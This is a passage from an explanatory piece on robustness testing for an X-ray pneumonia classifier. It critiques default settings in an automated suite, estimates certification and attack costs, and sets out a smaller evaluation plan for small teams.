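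Other defaults would not suit the X-ray classifier:

- **Noisy copies.** Auto-ART offers smoothing certificates with 100 or 1,000 copies. At σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, 100 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.75, so no scan could get a certificate for one grey level.
- **The pass mark.** The sample configuration passes a model with 40% robust accuracy. Nothing about the insurer's losses or patients supports that figure.
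- **The security score.** It adds 40% of clean accuracy, 40% of the share of attacks that fail and 20% of certified accuracy. At one grey level, the invented classifier scores about 0.83 on Hospital A's healthy scans. A program that calls every scan healthy scores 1.

An automated suite is best used as a first test and again after each update. A low score is strong evidence of weakness. After a high score, evaluators still have to run an adaptive attack, which Tramèr and colleagues argue nobody can automate. Talluri lists, among the field's riskiest untested assumptions, the belief that a fixed set of attacks can establish safety.

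### A smaller version

Developers may object that such an evaluation costs too much, especially for a model they retrain every month. Certification can be fairly quick. The 2019 smoothing experiments processed 100,000 noisy copies in 110 seconds. At that speed, one graphics processor would take about three hours to process 10,000 copies of each of the 1,000 main scans. The attacks need roughly 100,000 gradients per scan at each radius, which would take about a week for both radii. A diffusion denoiser would make both certification and the attacks much slower. Designing the adaptive attack is probably the largest expense, because it takes a specialist's time.

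The objection is therefore strongest for small teams without such a specialist. They can reduce the work as follows:

| | Full version | Smaller version |
|---|---|---|
| Scans without pneumonia | 500 from each hospital | 200 from Hospital A, 100 from Hospital B |
| Margin on certified accuracy | 4.3 and 4.4 points | 6.8 and 9.8 points |
| Noisy copies per certificate | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Radii | One and four grey levels | One grey level |
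| Rival defences | Tuned equally | None |
| Computing time | About a week | About a day |

With 1,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001 per scan, a scan needs about 98% of the votes to be certified for one grey level, compared with 97% in the full version, so some scans will move from certified to undecided. The team also can no longer claim that its defence is better than another, and must state that it did not test the larger changes that auditors miss.

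Any version of the evaluation should keep the parts that take little work: a written threat model, test scans that nobody used for tuning, the undecided share, and the version and date. The team also needs to run at least one attack on the complete defence, which it can try on 50 scans first. If the attack succeeds on nearly all of them, the team can stop, because no later test can show that those scans are robust.
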